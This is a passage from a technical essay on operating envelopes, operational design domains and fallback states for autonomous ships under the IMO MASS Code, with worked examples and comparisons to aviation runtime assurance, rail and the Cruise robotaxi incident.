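The IMO defines the operating envelope as the description of a ship's "operational capabilities and limitations". The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a single system or function is designed to operate as intended. It covers external conditions, such as weather and location, and internal ones, such as a failed component. For example, the ODD of a detector with two cameras could include running on only one.

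The Code defines the concept of operations (ConOps) only briefly, as a document describing the characteristics of the ship. An annex lists its contents, which include the ship's functions and technical particulars, the envelope, the fallback states, any remote operations centre, the role of people, and any departures from existing rules. The envelope is therefore one part of the ConOps and itself includes the ODD of each relevant system.

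An illustrative envelope for the cargo ship shows how the two levels fit together.

| Visibility | Camera detector | Lookout at night | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 miles | Inside its ODD | Officer with detector | Inside its envelope |
| 1 to 3 miles | Outside its ODD | Officer with a second person, at reduced speed | Inside its envelope, in a degraded state |
| Under 1 mile | Outside its ODD | No approved arrangement | Outside its envelope |

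When visibility drops to two miles, the detector is outside the conditions it is approved for, but the ship can continue because a person takes over the task. Below one mile, the ship has to enter a predefined fallback state.

IMO gives no formula for this relationship, but one can write it down. Let $D_{ja}$ be the conditions in which agent $a$, a person or a machine, can safely perform function $j$. The envelope $O$ is then

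$$O = \bigcap_j \bigcup_a D_{ja}$$

which means that every necessary function has at least one approved performer. If the envelope were simply the overlap of all the systems' domains, the ship would leave it whenever any one system left its own. If it were everything that any domain covers, the ship could sail in conditions where the detector worked and the steering did not. When IMO writes that the envelope "includes" the ODDs, it is best to read this as a requirement to describe them there.

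### From road vehicles to ships

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International defined it in J3016, its classification of driving automation, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, including restrictions on weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. A motorway system might work only on divided roads, in dry weather and below 60 km/h. J3016 classes forward collision warning as level 0, meaning no driving automation, and does not apply the ODD to that level. Engineers in shipping and aviation therefore had to extend the concept to cover systems that give advice.

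Researchers proposed the operational design domain (ODD) for autonomous ships in 2017, and the Japanese classification society ClassNK used the term in its 2020 guidelines. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) argued that the ODD was not enough. It compared the guidelines of the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies, and found that all but Bureau Veritas required the approval documents to include the ship's geographical area. An owner who moved the ship to another fjord, or sold it, might therefore have to pay for much of the approval again.

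The other problem was that the ODD leaves out people. Carmakers were aiming for vehicles that drive themselves, but Rødseth and colleagues expected ships to share control between people and automation. A large ship is valuable enough to justify staffing a control centre, and it usually moves slowly enough for an operator to step in. Software also cannot reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do.

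Their envelope therefore allocates each task to people, automation or both, and uses two times to decide when a person may leave the controls. The response deadline $T_{DL}$ is the minimum time for which the automation can keep a process safe without human help. The maximum response time $T_{MR}$ is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. They suggest a $T_{MR}$ of about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and one minute for someone who is awake but busy. An operator may leave if the automation can calculate its own deadline and $T_{DL} > T_{MR}$. When several functions run at once, the shortest deadline applies.

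A voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway illustrates the approach. The round trip's 20 legs and port operations are reduced to six general use cases, such as transit in sheltered water. Ranges of variables like traffic density, wave height and depth under the keel define each use case. For every function and every condition in the envelope, exactly one arrangement determines who is in charge. A gap would leave nobody in charge, and an overlap would let the operator and the automation each leave the task to the other.

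A new route then needs much less work if each of its use cases $U'_j$ fits inside an approved use case $U_i$:

$$\forall j\ \exists i:\ U'_j \subseteq U_i \ \Rightarrow\ O' \subseteq O$$

If the approval covers waves up to two metres and five vessels within six miles, a fjord with 1.5-metre waves and four vessels in that range passes the test. The test is logically sound, but it covers only the variables that somebody listed. The new fjord might have a floodlit fish farm whose glare hides the boats behind it, and glare may not be on the list. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers were still working on how to ensure an envelope is complete.

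IMO adopted about half of the proposal. The Code's envelope includes the division of tasks but also the "geographic area of operations", so an Administration can continue to approve ships for named waters. The annex on the ConOps also allows the more general approach, because its examples of geographical limitations are radio coverage and traffic density, which an applicant can state without naming a place.

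Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, published a refined framework in 2025, written in consultation with the University of Warwick. The framework extends the operational design domain (ODD) with system-level configurations, the division of tasks between people and automation, and transitions between states. The transitions matter because a system can be unsafe while it switches between two safe arrangements. If fog can close in on the cargo ship within five minutes, but the second person needs 15 minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and adjust to the dark, the ship can spend ten minutes without either approved lookout arrangement in place.

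The same university has promoted the ODD across transport. WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) recommended a common assurance framework for land, air and sea, based on the ODD. WMG (2024) reported that the ODD had been widely adopted in safety processes, but acknowledged that additional concepts such as the envelope were needed. The shared vocabulary is useful, though the ODD used for road vehicles still does not specify who is awake.

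### Drawing up and certifying an envelope

An applicant starts by choosing the envelope's parameters. IMO expects them to cover the ship's functions and use cases, its area, radio coverage and traffic, environmental limits, limits for each mode of operation, the division of tasks, and anything else with a significant effect. The annex suggests specific quantities, including wind speed, sea state, visibility, water depth, current, daylight, and a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

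Each parameter needs a limit, and each limit needs a reason. For the cargo ship, a speed limit follows from the detector's range. If the detector finds small boats at range $R$, the officer and ship together need time $T$ to avoid one, and a boat may approach head-on at speed $v_b$, then the ship's speed must satisfy

$$v_s \le \frac{R}{T} - v_b$$

With a detection range of 1.4 nautical miles, four minutes to react and turn, and a boat approaching at 5 knots, the ship may travel at up to 16 knots. If the detection range falls to one nautical mile, the limit drops to 10 knots. The four minutes are an assumption about both the officer and the ship, so the limit holds only for the crew arrangement used to calculate it.

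The applicant therefore has to decide the division of tasks and the limits together. IMO asks for a summary covering normal, abnormal and emergency situations, with enough detail for the Administration to evaluate the operators' workload. An officer who also handles the radio and the cargo paperwork may need more than four minutes.

The risk assessment is formally the next step, but in practice applicants carry it out while defining the envelope. Under the Code, an ODD should be based on the results of a risk assessment, and the risk assessment should consider the envelope or the ConOps. Applicants therefore propose an envelope, look for hazards within it, tighten the limits or add safeguards, and repeat the process.

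Tests must then show that the limits are in the right place. IMO requires the verification and validation plan to consider boundary conditions, unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states. Simulation may supply part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale testing. Full-scale tests are hard to arrange at the edges of an envelope because testers cannot control conditions such as visibility. A sensible plan would simulate many conditions around each limit, including some beyond it, and use sea trials to check the simulator's results for a few of them. If the detector's range shrinks gradually as visibility falls below a three-mile limit, a small error in judging visibility does little harm, but if the range collapses at 2.8 miles, the limit needs a wider margin.

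The approved conditions go into the MASS Record, a form permanently attached to the ship's safety certificate. One table lists, for each phase of the voyage, who performs each function, who supervises it, and where they are. Another lists environmental, geographical, operational and other limitations, with any differences between modes or between normal and degraded states. Because the Code has no advisory mode, the form does not clearly provide for an officer who acts on AI advice. The applicant would have to enter the detector's perception as an autonomous function and the officer as its supervisor, or explain the arrangement in a free-text box. An advisory system approved only under class rules has no MASS Record, and an officer is more likely to have to look up its limits in a product certificate or a manual.

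The owner should re-evaluate the ConOps after a change to hardware, software, operations or management. Larger modifications require an additional survey. IMO's example is software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability. A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable but still miss more kayaks than the previous version. The Administration would do well to list retraining in the approval as a change that needs new evidence.

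### A wave-height limit corrected for forecast error

Offshore engineers have worked with numerical envelopes for much longer. DNV-ST-N001 is DNV's standard for marine operations such as towing a platform or lowering equipment to the seabed. Some of these operations are weather-restricted, meaning short enough to plan around a forecast. Wang (2026), in the guide *DNV-ST-N001*, puts the dividing line at about three days and gives the rule as

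$$OP_{WF} = \alpha \times OP_{LIM}$$

where $OP_{LIM}$ is the sea state the operation can safely handle, $OP_{WF}$ is the highest forecast at which it may start, and $\alpha$ is a factor below 1 that allows for forecast error. Longer operations get a smaller factor, and better forecasts or wave measurements on site earn a larger one. According to the software help page *Alpha factors explained*, engineers look up the factor in the standard's tables using the operational limit and the lead time since the latest forecast.

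*Interrupt Criteria for DP-operated Devices* (Kaasen and Ludvigsen, 2022) illustrates the rule with a wave limit of 5 metres and a factor of 0.8, which give a forecast limit of 4.0 metres. The forecast must stay below this for the whole reference period, which is the planned duration plus an allowance for delays. Suppose a lift is planned to take 18 hours and the allowance is 12, so the reference period is 30 hours. The forecast shows waves of at most 3.6 metres for the first 18 hours and 4.2 metres at hour 26. The lift may not start, even though 4.2 metres is below the 5-metre limit and the work should be finished by hour 26. If on-site wave measurements justified a factor of 0.85, the forecast limit would rise to 4.25 metres and the lift could start.

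Kaasen and Ludvigsen give more freedom to operations that people can stop safely by also allowing the reference period to be the time needed to interrupt the work and bring everything to a safe condition. If the crew could do that in six hours at any stage, they could start the lift and keep checking six hours ahead.

*Alpha factors for the calculation of forecasted operational limits for marine operations*, a University of Stavanger thesis, explains that DNV introduced the factors for the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea, and then considers the Barents Sea. A ship that can handle 5-metre waves can handle them anywhere, but forecasts are better in some places than in others, so the margin for forecast error depends on location. This makes it harder to define an operating envelope without reference to geography.

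The factor also corrects only the forecast, and the operational limit may be too high. *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels* (Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas, 2026) points out that engineers often use the most probable maximum to describe a vessel's largest movement in a given sea state. Under the usual statistical model, a Gumbel distribution, the actual maximum exceeds this figure with probability $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent. For a simulated drilling rig, a high percentile of the maximum first reached the limit in waves 1 to 2 metres lower than the median did. The choice of statistic could therefore change the wave limit by more than the 1 metre that the factor of 0.8 took off in the example.

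Engineers could set a visibility limit for an AI detector in the same way, with a factor for forecast error. They would need a long record comparing forecast visibility with the distances at which the detector found boats, and few owners will have one.

### How aviation and rail define their domains

Aviation has long drawn operating limits as areas on a chart. Flight manuals typically show the permitted centre of gravity this way because the safe range changes with the aircraft's weight. Operating limits can also apply to advice. For example, existing collision-avoidance equipment gives no climb or descend instructions below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where a manoeuvre could be more dangerous than the other aircraft.

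*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a definition close to the automotive one but applies it to any AI-based system and its machine-learning parts. The agency's guidance separates the operational domain of the AI-based system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the trained component, and asks applicants to trace the parameters of one to the other. This separation resembles the two levels in the MASS Code.

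Railways define their operating domain mainly through the infrastructure. A European vehicle authorisation specifies an area of use (the networks where the vehicle may run), along with conditions and restrictions. Before using a new route within that area, the train company checks the vehicle against the route's recorded properties, such as track gauge, permitted axle load and power supply. This is close to the subset test that Rødseth and colleagues proposed for ships, and it works because the relevant properties are few, measurable and already in a register. How well a camera detects cars on level crossings depends on low sun, overhanging branches and the colour of the road surface, which the register was not designed to record.

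### Conditions the ship cannot measure

The IMO expects an autonomous system to detect whether its current state meets its operational design domain (ODD). A limit is of little use in service if nobody can tell when the ship has crossed it. But a visibility sensor on the mast measures only the air around it, which may be clear while a fog bank lies a mile ahead. A thin film of salt on the detector's lens can also shorten its range without any change in the weather.

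Traffic density is even harder to check. Suppose the envelope permits at most five vessels within six miles, and the ship counts them using radar, transponder signals and the detector itself. Small boats without transponders are the most likely to go uncounted, and they are the reason for having the detector. The count will therefore fall furthest below the true number when the detector is performing worst.

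If a condition in the operating envelope can't be measured, the applicant can replace it with something measurable that tends to accompany it, such as the season, the hour or the distance from the nearest marina. The substitute limit has to be stricter than the original because it will sometimes be wrong. The applicant can also remove the condition from the envelope and show that the ship is safe across the condition's whole range. A trained runtime monitor may help, but it will make errors of its own.

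### Limits that are safe singly but not together

Suppose sea trials in calm water support a speed of 16 knots, and trials at 10 knots support waves of up to 2 metres. An envelope with these two limits would also allow 16 knots in 2-metre waves, which neither trial tested. Waves of that height hide a small boat much of the time and might cut the detector's range from 1.4 miles to one. At 16 knots, the officer would then have less than three minutes instead of four.

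Christensen and colleagues distinguish an ODD's taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters affect each other. The limitations table in the MASS Record makes the taxonomy much easier to write than the ontology, although nothing prevents an applicant from attaching a formula or a chart.

Testing only the extreme values would not solve the problem. Six parameters with two extremes each give 64 combinations, which a simulator can manage, but the worst case may lie between the extremes. No single wave height could summarise the results for the drilling rig that Gutsch and colleagues simulated. Short, steep waves caused trouble before longer waves of the same height did. A moderate wind helped the rig slightly, while a strong one made matters worse. The rig coped better with waves arriving at an angle than with waves from straight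 ahead or from the side.

Interactions also affect how much margin a forecast needs. The same simulations included an accommodation vessel connected to another ship by a gangway. As the waves grew, the vessel lost operability gradually if it faced them, but steeply if they came from some angles off the bow. A half-metre forecast error had a modest effect head-on but could have a large one at those angles, so Gutsch and colleagues judge a single factor inadequate there. *Methodology for developing a response-based correction factor (alpha-factor)* proposes a factor based on the structure's response that accounts for forecast errors in both wave height and period.

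The division of tasks can fail in the same way. Suppose the automation can keep navigation safe for six minutes and the engines for eight, and an operator needs five minutes to take over either. Each function passes the test that $T_{DL} > T_{MR}$. But if both need the operator at once, and the operator takes over navigation first and spends four minutes settling it, nine minutes pass before the operator can turn to the engines, which is one minute too late. An envelope for one operator with several functions or ships therefore has to limit simultaneous requests as well as individual ones.

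### Perception tasks

An aircraft collision-avoidance system uses a few numbers, such as relative altitude and rates of climb, and engineers can state the permitted range of each. A camera detector receives millions of pixel values. Nobody can write useful limits for individual pixels, so the operational design domain (ODD) describes the scene in terms such as visibility, sun angle and wave height.

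Two scenes can match on all of these terms and still differ in a way that affects the model's performance. A white hull against a dark shore and a white hull against breaking waves may share the same visibility, light and sea state. Adding "contrast with the background" to the list would help with this pair, but other such pairs would remain. The range of objects is also open-ended. For example, it is unclear whether "small boat" includes a paddleboard, a half-sunk dinghy or a raft of driftwood with a person on it.

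One response is to define the domain by place and purpose instead of by appearance. An approval for a particular strait, with test images gathered there through a full year, covers many visual details that no list would mention. Rødseth and colleagues are right that geographical approval is expensive to repeat, but for a perception system the named area may stand in for variables that nobody knows how to write down. For a new area, a reasonable compromise would be to transfer the rest of the envelope by the subset test and ask for new local images for the detector.

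### Deriving the domain from data

Instead of asking experts to list the conditions in advance, Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the ODD from recorded operations. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. The method surrounds it with a bell-shaped score that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance, then combines the scores $\alpha_i$ of all the anchors:

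$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A new condition that scores 0.6 for one anchor and 0.5 for another gets a combined score of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. It counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using held-back records so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of similar conditions. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bell curves until those examples score low enough.

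Because the region follows the data, it can have holes and curved edges, which suits limits that interact. The researchers tested the method on simplified versions of the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, with about 622,000 and 386,000 anchor points. They already knew the correct ODD for both, so they could count the errors. More than 99 per cent of the conditions the method accepted were in the true ODD, compared with 79 and 74 per cent if it had accepted every test condition. In a separate test of the vertical part, they removed a region from the ODD. The simplest alternative, a convex shape stretched around all the data, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test points in that region, while the new method accepted 4 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent once it had examples from the region.

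The drawback was that the estimated domain was small. With the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of conditions like those recorded, the method recognised only 59 per cent of test conditions inside the true vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one. Much of the permitted range was missing from the recorded flights. Wrongly excluding permitted conditions is usually safer than wrongly accepting conditions outside the ODD, but an officer may start to ignore a system that keeps reporting that it is outside its domain.

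A more serious problem is that the method identifies the conditions people have operated in, which are not necessarily safe. If the cargo ship had often gone too fast through haze without meeting a boat, those trips would count as evidence that fast passages through haze belong in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues state that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the ODD, and they present the result as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case. They have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with operations that differ from the recorded ones.

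It also needs a lot of data and only a few numerical parameters. In a test with five parameters and sparse data, the derived region overlapped the true one at a fixed threshold by at most 3 per cent with the default width setting and by up to 59 per cent with another. The method is therefore of little use for a camera detector unless somebody first reduces the images to a few meaningful numbers, which is the problem it would need to solve. For now it looks most useful as a check on an envelope drawn up by experts. Where the experts permit conditions that the data don't cover, the applicant should explain why.

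### Widening an envelope in steps

An owner with little operating experience can ask for a narrow envelope and extend it as evidence accumulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration set a precedent with twin-engine airliners, which once had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985 it began to approve flights up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 up to 180. The longer limits required better engine records, with roughly 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180.

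Unlike an engine shutdown, a boat that the detector misses may go unnoticed. The cargo ship's owner would therefore need to keep the human lookout on the bridge during the first voyages in each new range of conditions, and compare the lookout's sightings with the detector's reports. The MASS Code supports this approach. A provisional certificate limits a ship under test to a specified area and period, and IMO expects extra safeguards during tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design.

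Each extension of the envelope needs evidence from the new conditions. Suppose the detector has missed nothing in 3,000 independent encounters, 2,970 in clear weather and 30 in haze. Together, these encounters suggest a miss rate below about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For haze alone, the rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. An owner who uses the pooled figure to extend the envelope into haze is relying almost entirely on encounters in clear weather.

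Each step in widening an envelope can require another risk assessment and another survey, which gives owners a reason to ask for a generous envelope at the start. Administrations could reduce this incentive by approving the whole sequence of steps in advance, with the evidence required for each. Another risk of small steps is that a reviewer who compares each proposal with the previous one may accept five modest extensions that nobody would have accepted as a single change. The Administration should judge every step against the original safety criterion, and agree beforehand which results would lead it to narrow the envelope again.

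## Runtime safety states: what happens when the envelope is left

Suppose visibility falls below one mile while the small cargo ship is under way at night. The ship is then outside its envelope but still moving, with other vessels nearby. The owner and the Administration therefore have to agree in advance what happens next. For example, the officer might slow to 5 knots, call the master to the bridge and make for a named anchorage.

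### The states and the changes between them

Engineers can describe such responses as a state machine, in which defined triggers move the ship from one state to another. The IMO's MASS Code defines the states. In normal operation, the ship is inside its envelope. This includes degraded states, in which something has gone wrong that could eventually force the ship out. The ship enters a predefined fallback state when it cannot stay inside the envelope. It is in an unsafe state if it has left the envelope and reached no fallback state. A contingency plan sets out emergency actions, such as calling for tugs or abandoning ship, for situations that no fallback state covers.

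| From | Trigger | To |
|---|---|---|
| Fully working | One system fails or leaves its ODD, but the ship can stay inside its envelope | Degraded state |
| Degraded state | The system recovers | Fully working |
| Either of these | The ship can no longer stay inside its envelope | Fallback state |
| Either of these | The ship leaves its envelope without reaching a fallback state, or exceeds its capabilities dangerously | Unsafe state |
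| Fallback state | The ship can safely return to its envelope | Normal operation |
| Fallback or unsafe state | The situation goes beyond the predefined fallback states | Contingency plan |

The last row involves some interpretation. IMO writes only that a deviation "beyond a predefined fallback state" should activate a contingency plan, and does not mention unsafe states there. But a ship that never reached its fallback state would presumably need a plan too.

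The definition of an unsafe state has two parts. The first covers a ship that, "owing to degraded performance" such as a fault, is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state. Read literally, this omits a fully working ship that runs into fog. The second part covers a system that exceeds its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. This would include the ship in fog and, because it does not mention the envelope, also a ship whose instruments all show it to be inside. For example, if salt on the lens has halved the detector's range and nobody has noticed, the ship is already in an unsafe state, but no trigger will fire.

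Engineers usually make the condition for returning to normal operation stricter than the condition for entering the fallback state. If a ship enters its fallback state when visibility drops below one mile and leaves it when visibility rises above one mile, a patchy fog bank could switch it between states every few minutes. A stricter return condition would be, for example, 1.3 miles of visibility for a quarter of an hour.

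### What a fallback state has to provide

Under chapter 8 of the Code, the owner should define in advance the conditions for entering a fallback state, the actions to take and the recovery procedure, all in testable form. A fallback state should keep the ship's condition from getting worse and avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. It should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The MASS Record lists each fallback state with its entry conditions and, if there are several, the order in which to try them.

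Other chapters add practical duties. Anchors should work remotely or autonomously during a fallback state, and the electrical system should keep supplying power. A ship that loses contact with its remote operations centre after a security incident should enter a fallback state and be able to remain in it until secure communications return. After a fire in a compartment directly linked to the ship's control, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state, but a fire confined to any other compartment should not force it into a fallback state.

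IMO also expects the ship to notify its crew and remote operators when it is entering a fallback state and while it remains there. Chapter 13 gives examples of events that call for an alert:

- the ship enters a fallback state, or recognises that it needs to;
- it leaves its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state;
- equipment fails in a way that removes a backup or significantly increases risk;
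- a critical system leaves its ODD, or is about to.

One power failure could trigger all four. Under the same chapter, a situation should raise no more than one alert where practicable, so the designer has to decide which of the four messages the officer most needs. The second is the strongest candidate because it means the prepared response has failed.

Paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" differently, stating that systems should recover from failures and "continue operating at a reduced performance level (fallback state)". In chapter 8, reduced performance inside the envelope is a degraded state. A designer who followed paragraph 9.6.2 might list "running on one camera" as the ship's fallback state. If that camera then failed, the ship would have nothing to fall back to, even though its documents listed a fallback state. It would also be a mistake to apply the chapter 8 duties to every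 loss of performance, because a ship with one broken camera would then head for an anchorage in clear weather. The form for the MASS Record supports the chapter 8 usage, because its entries for fallback states cover the ship as a whole and not individual systems. Designers would do best to use "fallback state" only for the ship as a whole and to call any lesser loss of performance "degraded".

### The time condition

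A fallback state protects nobody until the ship has reached it. Something first has to detect the problem, which takes a time $T_{det}$. A person or a program then has to choose a response, which takes $T_{dec}$, and the ship has to carry it out, which takes $T_{man}$. These steps follow one another, so if $T_{haz}$ is the time from the start of the problem until the accident, the fallback is usable only if

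$$T_{det} + T_{dec} + T_{man} < T_{haz}$$

Suppose the cargo ship's engine fails half a mile from some rocks and the ship, having lost its headway, drifts towards them at 2 knots. The ship will drift another 0.1 miles on its chain after the anchor holds, so the anchor must hold within 0.4 miles, or 12 minutes. The alarm takes one minute to identify the failure. The crew spend five minutes trying to restart the engine and one more deciding to anchor. Getting a sailor to the bow and the anchor to hold takes another four. The total is 11 minutes, which leaves a margin of one minute.

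If the current strengthens and the ship drifts at 3 knots, it has only eight minutes, and the same 11-minute response will leave it on the rocks. A rule set in advance could still save the ship by having the crew drop the anchor before trying the engine when near a downwind shore, which cuts the response to six minutes. The owner could instead keep the ship farther out. With an 11-minute response and a 3-knot drift, the minimum distance is $3 \times 11/60 + 0.1$, or 0.65 miles, which belongs in the envelope as a geographical limit.

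Real margins can be smaller than this. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power about four minutes before it struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The pilot ordered the crew to drop an anchor, but the ship was still moving at more than 6 knots when it hit the bridge, and six road workers died.

The condition also lowers the 16-knot speed limit calculated earlier for the small-boat detector, because the four minutes allowed there cover only decision and manoeuvre. If the camera image freezes just before the boat comes into range, and a self-test takes up to a minute to detect the fault, the total rises to as much as five minutes. The limit then falls to about 12 knots, even if the officer spots the boat by eye as soon as the alarm sounds. A faster self-test would recover most of the lost speed and would probably cost less than a better camera.

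When the sum is too long, engineers can also trigger the response earlier. Suppose visibility is falling by 0.1 miles a minute and the second lookout needs 15 minutes to get ready. The officer should then call the lookout at 4.5 miles to have both people in place at three. Some of those calls will be unnecessary because visibility recovers. IMO leaves it to the applicant to balance earlier warning against unnecessary calls. The Code states that people should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take over, but gives no number.

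### Runtime assurance

Aviation engineers use the same reasoning to put software they cannot fully verify into an aircraft. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a simple function that they can verify takes over whenever the complex one approaches a set boundary. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) defines an architecture for it. The standard is meant for functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring them at the design stage.

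Take an unmanned survey aircraft with a trained model that plans its path, and suppose it must never fly below 60 metres. A monitor reads the altitude and rate of descent. If the aircraft gets too low, a switch disconnects the model and connects a simple controller, which levels the wings and climbs. The switch has to act early enough for the climb to work. If the aircraft descends at speed $w$, the switch takes time $\tau$, and the controller can accelerate upwards at $a$, the aircraft will lose a height of

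$$h = w\tau + \frac{w^2}{2a}$$

With a half-second delay and an acceleration of 5 m/s², an aircraft descending at 10 m/s loses 15 metres before it levels off, so the switch has to act at 75 metres to keep it from going below 60. At 20 m/s the aircraft loses 50 metres, so the switch has to act at 110. A single altitude limit would be either dangerous in a fast descent or needlessly strict in a slow one.

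US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the complex function. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually compares the aircraft's projected path with a terrain map. If the pilot has almost run out of time to pull up, perhaps after losing consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level, climbs and then hands back control.

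Runtime assurance mostly shifts the need for proof from the learned component to the architecture around it. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, Collins Aerospace (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the surrounding architecture, ideally formally verified, to keep that behaviour from affecting safety. The monitor, the switch and the backup controller therefore have to be trustworthy. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards, F3269 requires them to meet the level of design assurance set by the aircraft's safety assessment. The method is still developing, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, describe the thinking behind a second revision of the standard.

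The method works only where the monitor can measure the danger without relying on the function it is checking. On the cargo ship, a monitor could compare an AI planner's route with charted depths and reject any leg that is too shallow. The charts and the position fix can be wrong, but their errors do not come from the planner. Checking whether the small-boat detector has missed a boat is harder, because any instrument that could find the missed boat would itself be a better detector. Engineers can instead estimate how far to trust the detector. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) takes this approach for automated parking. However, such an estimate is itself a model and gives a much weaker guarantee than an altimeter.

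### Whether a safe state always exists

The whole approach assumes that there is somewhere safe to go. Written out, the assumption is that for every condition $x$ in the envelope $O$, at least one fallback state $F$ is close enough:

$$\forall x \in O\ \ \exists F:\quad T(x \to F) < T_{haz}(x)$$

Here $T(x \to F)$ is the total time to detect the problem, choose $F$ and reach it. The envelope should exclude conditions that fail this test, unless the designer can show that the functions concerned will keep working. How demanding this requirement is depends heavily on the vehicle.

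Trains come closest to having a universal safe state, which is being stopped. For more than a century, railway engineers have designed equipment so that a broken wire or a loss of air pressure applies the brakes. Even so, stopping is sometimes the wrong response. In November 1996, a lorry shuttle caught fire in the Channel Tunnel. The fire procedure was to keep going and deal with the fire outside, but a warning light indicated a possible derailment, for which the correct response was to stop. The driver stopped inside the tunnel, where smoke surrounded the train. Each procedure made sense by itself, but nobody had adequately resolved what to do when both applied.

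An aircraft cannot stop safely in flight, so its fallback is to fly in a different way and then land. This is why aircraft have several independent flight computers and twin-engine airliners must stay within a set flying time of an airport. This limit restricts how long the fallback manoeuvre, the diversion flight, can take.

A stopped ship still drifts with the wind and current. Drifting for several hours may be acceptable in mid-ocean but hazardous in a narrow channel. An anchor holds only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed suitable, so the ship's best fallback changes along the route. The fallback also depends on equipment designed for people to operate. *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) points out that an uncrewed ship has nobody to release the claw that secures the anchor chain or tend the windlass brake. Some offshore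 vessels can hold position with thrusters, but not after a total loss of power. Their operators follow a colour-coded status that resembles the states described here.

A car can usually stop within seconds, but it then blocks the road. SAE's J3016 calls the road-transport equivalent of a fallback state a "minimal risk condition". It defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, but does not say how low the risk must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith reports having pushed for four years to add a limit, and regrets that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". IMO does set a loosely defined limit for ships, which is that a fallback state should not result in intolerable risk.

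### A fallback chosen from mistaken beliefs

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over after a crash is a sensible fallback in most collisions because it clears the lane for other traffic and emergency vehicles. The software did so here because it had incorrectly classified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024). Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had engaged, found that the system failed to detect where the woman was and incorrectly identified both the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis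 reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Together these errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

The car did have a better option, and had briefly taken it. To see what could justify leaving that option, let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $H_d$ the harm of dragging that person, and $H_b$ the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

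$$p\,H_d < H_b$$

If dragging a person is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane, the car should move only when $p$ is below 0.1 per cent. Few perception systems could support that much confidence seconds after a collision they had failed to classify correctly. A software designer who considers only which type of crash is most likely will never make this comparison, even though "side impact" could be the most probable explanation and still be far too uncertain to justify moving the car.

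Pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly detected what is around and beneath it, whereas staying still requires much less information. After a perception failure, the default should therefore be the fallback that relies least on perception. The designer needs separate, reliable evidence for exceptions, such as a car that has stopped on a railway line or caught fire. IMO's provision for independent fallback states is best read with this in mind, because two states are not independent if the same incorrect information can make both dangerous or make the software choose the wrong one.

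The same could happen at sea. If the cargo ship hit a small boat and the ship's software misclassified the impact as a collision with driftwood, an automatic response that reversed the engine or used thrusters to hold position could pull survivors into a propeller.

Human supervision did not prevent the dragging. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, filed with the California regulator by Cruise (2024), cites interview notes in which a remote assistance operator saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The investigators could not confirm this with the operator, but it fits the time condition, since the manoeuvre was probably over before a person in Arizona could have understood the video and intervened. The company was also slow to learn what its fallback had done. Its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.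 The first company-wide message that the car had moved with the woman underneath came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Many of the company's leaders then lost their jobs, and it cut 24 per cent of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### Many vehicles falling back at once

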